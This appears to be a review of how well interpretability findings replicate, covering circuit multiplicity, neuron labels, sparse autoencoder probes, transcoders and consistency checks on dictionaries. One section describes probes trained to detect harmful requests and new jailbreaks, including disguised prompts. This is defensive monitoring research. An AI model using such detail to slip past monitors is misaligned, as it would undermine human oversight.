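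Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit in it and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

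They also started with two hand-picked algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying them out. A group counted only if changing its neurons affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test, in 159 different placements. Across the larger set of networks they trained, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number of interpretations rose steeply with network size. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced that number but did not eliminate the problem.

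Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently, but the problem also occurs in at least one older language model, GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could identify the indirect object with every other connection cut, and penalised the search for reusing connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were right 100% of the time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used.

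Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the task, but in their data, circuits for the task as a whole do seem to share a small core. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits they collected, and those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. Removing three of the 11 from the circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about what guessing would give. The researchers could find good circuits without those three only by splitting the task into two sentence patterns and searching for circuits for each pattern separately.

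Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, based on 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The task was to copy a sequence, and they varied only how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the other. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

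Makou and colleagues found different circuits even when they repeated their search with equally common words. A difference between the rhyme circuits in Gemma and Claude therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two searches of Gemma. The prompts also have to match, because *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task in one model can overlap little and often fail on each other's prompts.

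Whether this matters depends on how the explanation is used. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model without being the only correct one. A developer who shows that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour has a real result, but needs more evidence to claim that the model produces the behaviour only through that circuit.

### What a result on an open model should do to belief about a closed one

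This worked example shows roughly how much an outside test should count when assessing a claim that a closed model has some mechanism. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption (invented) | Probability |
|---|---|
| The closed model has the mechanism, judging by the developer's evidence | 60% |
| The open model has it, if the closed model does | 70% |
| The open model has it, if the closed model does not | 30% |
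| The test is positive, if the open model has the mechanism | 80% |
| The test is positive, if the open model lacks it | 10% |

If the closed model has the mechanism, the chance of a positive test on the open model is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If it does not, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the closed model has the mechanism:

after a positive result: (0.6 × 0.59) / (0.6 × 0.59 + 0.4 × 0.31) = 0.74

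after a null result: (0.6 × 0.41) / (0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.69) = 0.47

Belief about the closed model rises from 60% to 74% or falls to 47%. Belief about the open model moves much further, from 54% to either 90% or 21%. Even a perfect test could only raise the closed-model figure to 78% or lower it to 39%, because the remaining uncertainty is about how similar the two models are.

A small open model is less informative, especially when the result is null. Suppose it has only a 40% chance of having the mechanism if the closed model does, and a 20% chance if the closed model doesn't. A positive result now puts the probability that the closed model has the mechanism at 70%. A null result puts it at 55%, barely below the starting point, because the small model would probably have lacked the mechanism anyway.

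Testing more models helps if they are different enough. With the original numbers, null results on two open models would lower the figure to 35%, assuming the two results are independent given the truth about the closed model. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have the same developer and probably share much of their training data, so a second Gemma result should count for less.

A null result is stronger evidence against a claim that every language model has the mechanism. If that claim were true, a null result could only occur because the test missed the mechanism, which happens 20% of the time in this example.

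Nosek and Errington count 90 successes (47%) in recent attempts to replicate 190 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The claims that did not replicate are not necessarily false. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* works through a case in which 91% of the original positive findings are true but only 58% are expected to replicate.

### Verdicts and independence

Each claim in the later sections gets one of four verdicts.

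| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least one further test that could have failed gave the result the claim predicts, and no equally sound test disagrees. If the claim is causal, the test has to change something inside the model, for example by steering or ablation. |
| Qualified | The tests support only a narrower or weaker version of the claim, or sound tests disagree with one another. |
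| Contradicted | A test that was able to detect the effect gave a result that conflicts with the claim itself, and not only with a broader version of it. |
| Untested | Nobody has published a further test that could raise or lower confidence in the claim. A null result belongs here if nothing shows that the test could have found the effect. |

The verdict on a replication depends on which models the claim covers. "Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes" and "language models plan their rhymes" are different claims. A positive result on Gemma can confirm that Gemma plans rhymes and supports the general claim. It may also make the claim about Haiku more believable, but it doesn't test it. A null result on Gemma would contradict "all language models plan their rhymes" and qualify a looser claim about language models in general, but it cannot contradict the claim about Haiku.

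Each verdict comes with a note on who ran the test. "Original team" means the people behind the finding tested it again. "Connected" covers the developer's research fellows, contractors and partners, and groups it funded or gave special access for the work. "Unconnected" means the group had none of these ties and worked from public materials. Connected researchers may know details that help a test succeed and may also have more reason to want it to. The note does not change the verdict, but a confirmation from an unconnected group deserves more weight than an equally careful one from the original team.

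## Re-examining findings on models the developer released

When critics test a finding on the same model it describes, differences between models can't explain a conflicting result, so the result is harder to dismiss. OpenAI made such a check possible in 2023 by labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and publishing the labels with their scores.

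### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". To score each explanation, they had GPT-4 simulate the neuron by predicting its activations from the explanation alone.

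OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It also warned that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these labels, out of roughly 1,700 by their count. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the label, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, then asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the label.

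The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their labels (precision), and only 50% of the text on which they fired fit the labels (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the labels contain information. Even so, the "days of the week" neuron, for example, fired in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

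A wrong label can score well because OpenAI's score used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", then about 99.5% of the time none of the five random passages will contain it and expose the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the output. For example, the model might read "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They swapped values this way in groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals.

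On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Swapping the number neurons changed it more often than that, but far less often than swapping neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words. The test could therefore detect neurons that affect the answer, but choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels mostly missed them.

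Huang and colleagues, who were unconnected to OpenAI, showed that even the best labels are a poor guide to a neuron's weaker activations and to its effect on the output. They did not show that the labels misdescribe what activates a neuron most, because they counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's claim concerned each neuron's strongest activations.

### SAE features as classifiers

SAEs were meant to provide better units of analysis than neurons, and Lieberum and colleagues hoped they would eventually help fix hallucinations and prevent deception by AI agents. A more modest use is classification. An ordinary probe uses all the activations at one place in the model, while an SAE probe uses only a few features, which might make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

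In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

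Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and measured it on another, so that the test results couldn't influence the choice. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average result. They expected the probes to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried training on as few as two examples, making one answer rare, and flipping up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

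SAE probes also performed worse on unfamiliar prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

These results conflict with a 2024 Anthropic report that SAE probes slightly outperformed the alternatives at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every probe read only the last token. Anthropic had instead used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Copying that step raised the SAE win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines included a probe that could also read the whole prompt. Anthropic's dataset may be one of the few on which SAE probes win, but Kantamneni and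 colleagues had no access to it. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared when they found a strong baseline.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as those that asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

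On the same scale, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. On familiar kinds of prompt, a linear probe trained on the Gemma Scope reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on the new prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

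The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set did not. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before training their final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that exposed mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset, although ordinary logistic regression also exposed them.

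These probes were only part of the reason Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues also cited known flaws in SAEs, other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering them (the steering results came from the AxBench benchmark), and the shortage of convincing successes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the separate question of whether SAEs beat random baselines.

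Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, replied that even a perfect SAE might not make better probes. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use the feature labels to decide which features a classifier may use. Another commenter pointed out that "harmful intent" is a human category, and the model may use a slightly different one. If so, a good SAE would find the model's version and do worse on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

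A member of the DeepMind team answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the cause. The probing results show that a method that takes less compute was better at a job many people expected SAEs to do well, but they don't show that the features are wrong.

Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team writes that it hopes the dictionaries will be useful to other researchers, and that the newer Gemma 3 models should let them study more complex behaviour. The team also changed the training to reduce two known flaws: features that fire on a large share of all tokens, and feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" doesn't fire on "lion" because a more specific feature fires instead.

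The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim that SAE features help in practical tasks. The features help people explore data, but results on Gemma 2 9B contradict the narrower claim that they make better classifiers. Anthropic's biology result remains untested. Two of Gemma Scope's makers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked on both studies, so both studies were connected to the developer. The two had more reason to want a positive result, which makes the negative one more convincing.

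### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argued that transcoders make it easier to trace circuits through MLPs, with no loss of quality compared with SAEs. For two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier one to the later one is:

contribution = z × (d · e)

Here z is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction the later feature reads. Only z depends on the prompt, so researchers can use the weights alone to calculate how strongly two features are connected.

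Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs by replacing an MLP's output with each one's approximation and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at the same sparsity. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

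Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs did at the same sparsity. They suggested that transcoders might suit newer MLP designs less well, that JumpReLU or other training details might help SAEs more, or that one of the two studies might contain an error.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) then tested both tools and a "skip transcoder", which adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. The label score here is accuracy on the detection test.

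| Model | Active features per token | Tool | Label score | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | SAE | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | SAE | 67.2% | 0.79% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | Transcoder | 77.5% | 1.46% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | Skip transcoder | 81.1% | 0.59% |
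| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | SAE | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | Skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.53% |

Plain transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs but were less accurate even on Pythia, so a newer MLP design can't fully explain the Gemma result. Skip transcoders were better on both measures, although part of their accuracy comes from a linear path that no feature explains. Google DeepMind later included them in Gemma Scope 2 and recommended them for tracing circuits.

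The newest study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that closely match a single MLP neuron, which suggests that these features are not new units. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations, with the largest share in the 27B model. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction also preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did.

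Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately and were much better at finding specific two-word phrases. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of the transcoder features, but the neurons' weaker activations mixed several topics. This fits the GPT-2 XL result, where labels based on strong activations described the other activations poorly.

Later work supports the claim that transcoders match or beat SAEs on interpretability, but whether they do so on accuracy depends on the model and the type of transcoder. Nanda worked on both the original study and Gemma Scope, while Paulo and colleagues, at EleutherAI, had no connection to the original study.

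### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

In November 2025, OpenAI tried training a model to be readable from the start by forcing most of its weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the smallest circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with similar prediction loss. The circuits alone could perform the tasks, and removing them severely damaged performance. OpenAI released models along with their circuits.

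Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, re-examined a released model that has about 99% of its weights set to zero and was trained on Python code. They asked whether a short rule could describe when each of the remaining weights matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for what those tokens had in common.

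They scored each rule by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. In an invented example, removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, reversing 80% of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, reversing 10%. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8 and passes their threshold of 0.75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half the text, and its average score had to hold up reliably on ten new samples.

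About 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. Pythia was trained on different text, so a better comparison is another pair of models, one sparse and one dense, with the same design and training text. In that pair, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

An independent group confirmed OpenAI's general claim that sparse weights make a model easier to interpret, using a test that changed the model directly. However, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable short rule. No outside group appears to have repeated the 16-fold comparison or the removal experiments, so the more specific claims about the circuits remain untested.

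### What carries over to closed models

Testing a finding on the developer's released model doesn't show whether it holds for closed models. The comparison between transcoders and SAEs came out differently on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, so there is little reason to assume that either result holds for Claude. OpenAI found that its labelling method worked worse on larger models, which suggests that the GPT-2 XL figures may be too favourable for a modern model. OpenAI's weight-sparse models differ even more from closed models, because they were trained specifically to be readable. OpenAI has also trained linear maps, called bridges, to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, but outsiders couldn't do this for a closed model without its weights.

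Faults in a method carry over more easily from one model to another. Five random passages will usually miss a rare counterexample, whichever model the neuron comes from, and a weak baseline can make an SAE look useful on any model. Critics who find such a fault have good reason to doubt closed-model results obtained the same way, but they can't tell how wrong those results are without access to the model and the data.

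Developers also choose which models to release, and they know outsiders will check their findings on those models. Outsiders can't do the same for closed models, so the results of checks on released models could make closed-model findings look more reliable than they are.

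## Control tests with random networks and retrained dictionaries

Training an SAE on any network produces features, even if the network has learned nothing. Some features in a published dictionary may therefore reflect the text or the training method more than anything the model learned. Researchers check for this by training SAEs on networks with random weights, training the same SAE twice, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

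### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In one copy, they replaced every weight with noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were before any training. Finally, they fed the trained models meaningless input, for which no label should work, by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

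They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model label them. Their main score came from a test called fuzzing, in which a model is given passages with some words marked and uses the label to judge whether those words activate the feature. In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the scores for meaningless input were close to chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

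In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a random-weights control on a one-layer model and found that label scores distinguished the trained network from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones at the smallest model sizes they tested, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the values of its properties, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the properties' directions. A random layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same z but new directions, so an SAE can recover z from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues showed in toy networks that this can happen and that random layers may also make activations sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains the Pythia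 results.

The features themselves did differ, with those in the random networks often responding to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy, which is zero when a feature fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many tokens and still fitted their labels.

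Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that an SAE has found learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling method. This explanation is plausible because a feature that fires on one word is the easiest to label.

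### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE instead. One version fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. A third, "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These are the results for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token:

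| SAE | Explained variance | Classification with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. Only the soft-frozen baseline comes close to trained SAEs on reconstruction and editing, although the paper's headline claim is that the random baselines match them. The soft-frozen version had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, but only about 30% of features with a random encoder scored above 0.7.

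The soft-frozen directions are also not fully random. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Training can therefore still give them a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can shape these features a lot. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the classification score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, which supports the paper's view that these scores are a weak test of what an SAE has learned.

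Classification is the easiest of these tests to pass by luck, because a dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that happen to track almost any concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and found that two of its scores should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. A gap like 0.72 against 0.69 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

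*Sanity Checks* also tests SAEs on synthetic activations, for which the true directions are known. Each activation was a sum of a few directions from a set of 3,200, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs".

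### Matching features between two training runs

If an SAE finds structure that is really in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

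Because feature numbers are arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose compared features by the cosine similarity of their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

They then used a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm to pair every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, so that the average similarity was as high as possible. In this invented example, each dictionary has two features:

| | B1 | B2 |
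|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2 and gives a total of 1.00. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

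Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features had poor labels, but some had very good ones, so a single run can miss an interpretable feature. One well-labeled feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1.

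The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, the basic ReLU type had more overlap than TopK, which sets all but the k strongest features for each token to zero.

Paulo and Belrose also report that Google DeepMind told them every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same random seed. If outsiders find similar features in the dictionaries for two neighbouring layers, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

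### Why other studies report higher consistency

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency. They report a value of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the same model for which Paulo and Belrose found 42%.

Much of the gap probably comes from using different measures. Song and colleagues report the average similarity of matched pairs, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of pairs above a threshold. If five pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.65, the average is 0.77 but only 40% pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average and two different shares, which makes such comparisons easier.

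The SAEs differed too. Song and colleagues' SAEs had half as many features, were trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP, and used the settings that gave the highest consistency in a search. Consistency also depended on how often a feature fired, with average similarity ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This matters for safety work because a feature for something like deception may well be rare.

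In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| Study | Model | SAE type and number of features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
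| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 33,000 | Shared by two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 | Shared by two runs | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK, 16,000 | Average similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,000 | Stable features | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | JumpReLU, 16,000 | Stable features | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU, 16,000 | Stable features | 81% |

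The three GPT-2 SAEs had roughly 60 active features per token. The ReLU version was the most stable but explained less of the variance, 83% against 89% for TopK. Song and colleagues instead ranked TopK above ReLU for stability, and noted that many features in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired. Differences in training may explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have settled it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, about 10% of the TopK dictionary, matter less than the stable ones. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. This still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. The unstable features' labels also more often described surface details such as fragments of words.

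Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise. One explanation is that different SAEs can describe the same region with different directions. If some activations vary only within a plane, one SAE might describe that plane with directions pointing north and east, and another with northeast and northwest. None of the directions match, but both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature.

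When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the label scores could still be high, but the stable share fell sharply. Retraining therefore revealed a problem that label scores alone would not have shown.

Training on more data also makes dictionaries more consistent, but good reconstruction scores can hide how much data is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched it. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme case, in which training looked finished judging by reconstruction, but the decoder directions of separate runs were barely more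 alike than random ones. An individual with a small budget could therefore train a dictionary that reconstructs activations well but has many features that a second run would not find.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE has, and this choice changes what they find. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries also merge features and add information that smaller ones miss.

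Leask and colleagues' first method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary lacked that information and the feature is novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, they remove the overlapping features before adding the new one.

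They applied this to eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two from Gemma Scope. The GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in the 768-feature dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some information, not just representing it with a broader feature.

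Merging happens because the sparsity penalty rewards using fewer features at a time. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and uses only "blue square". The second description is sparser, but it hides that the model handles colour and shape separately.

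To look for merged features in a real dictionary, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was trained on a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

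The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts may not fully account for the Einstein feature. But the meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of a similarly small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the features of small ones. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They still consider SAEs useful, and suggest trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

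### Claims about features in closed models

Anthropic ran some of these controls itself. Bricken and colleagues ran the random-weights test and compared dictionaries of several sizes for their one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a larger one had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Outsiders can't run the other controls without access to Claude's weights.

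Even so, a claim such as "Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for errors in code" mostly holds. It means that a certain direction is active on such errors and that steering along it changes the output. Both can be true even if a second SAE would have missed that direction or split it in two. The random-network results do weaken claims that rest only on a label score, especially for features that fire on a single word. The code-error feature has better support because steering it had the predicted effects.

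Claims about a whole dictionary are less well supported. The number of features found for a topic depends on the dictionary's size, and failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. No single dictionary that Paulo and Belrose trained was close to complete, though they mention the hope that a complete list of features could one day show that a model will never lie.

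Anthropic's conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find a model's true features is rated "qualified". Many features recur across training runs and dictionary sizes, but no size tested gave a complete and unique set. Anthropic's finding that label scores distinguish trained from random networks is also rated "qualified", because the difference was smaller in larger models. Groups unconnected to Anthropic ran the main tests of both claims.

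Song and colleagues argue that consistency matters most when outsiders cannot check the data behind a feature. Outsiders cannot do so for the features in Anthropic's system cards, such as the one for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" in Claude Mythos Preview. Without releasing the model, Anthropic could train a second SAE on the same activations and report whether that feature reappears.

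## Repeating the Golden Gate Claude steering experiment

Even a feature that reappears in every retrained dictionary may be a poor tool for changing what a model writes. The best-known attempt to steer a model with a feature is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024 with its Golden Gate Bridge feature strongly amplified. Several groups have since tried similar steering on Gemma and Llama.

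### The original experiment

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any in their 34-million-feature dictionary. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

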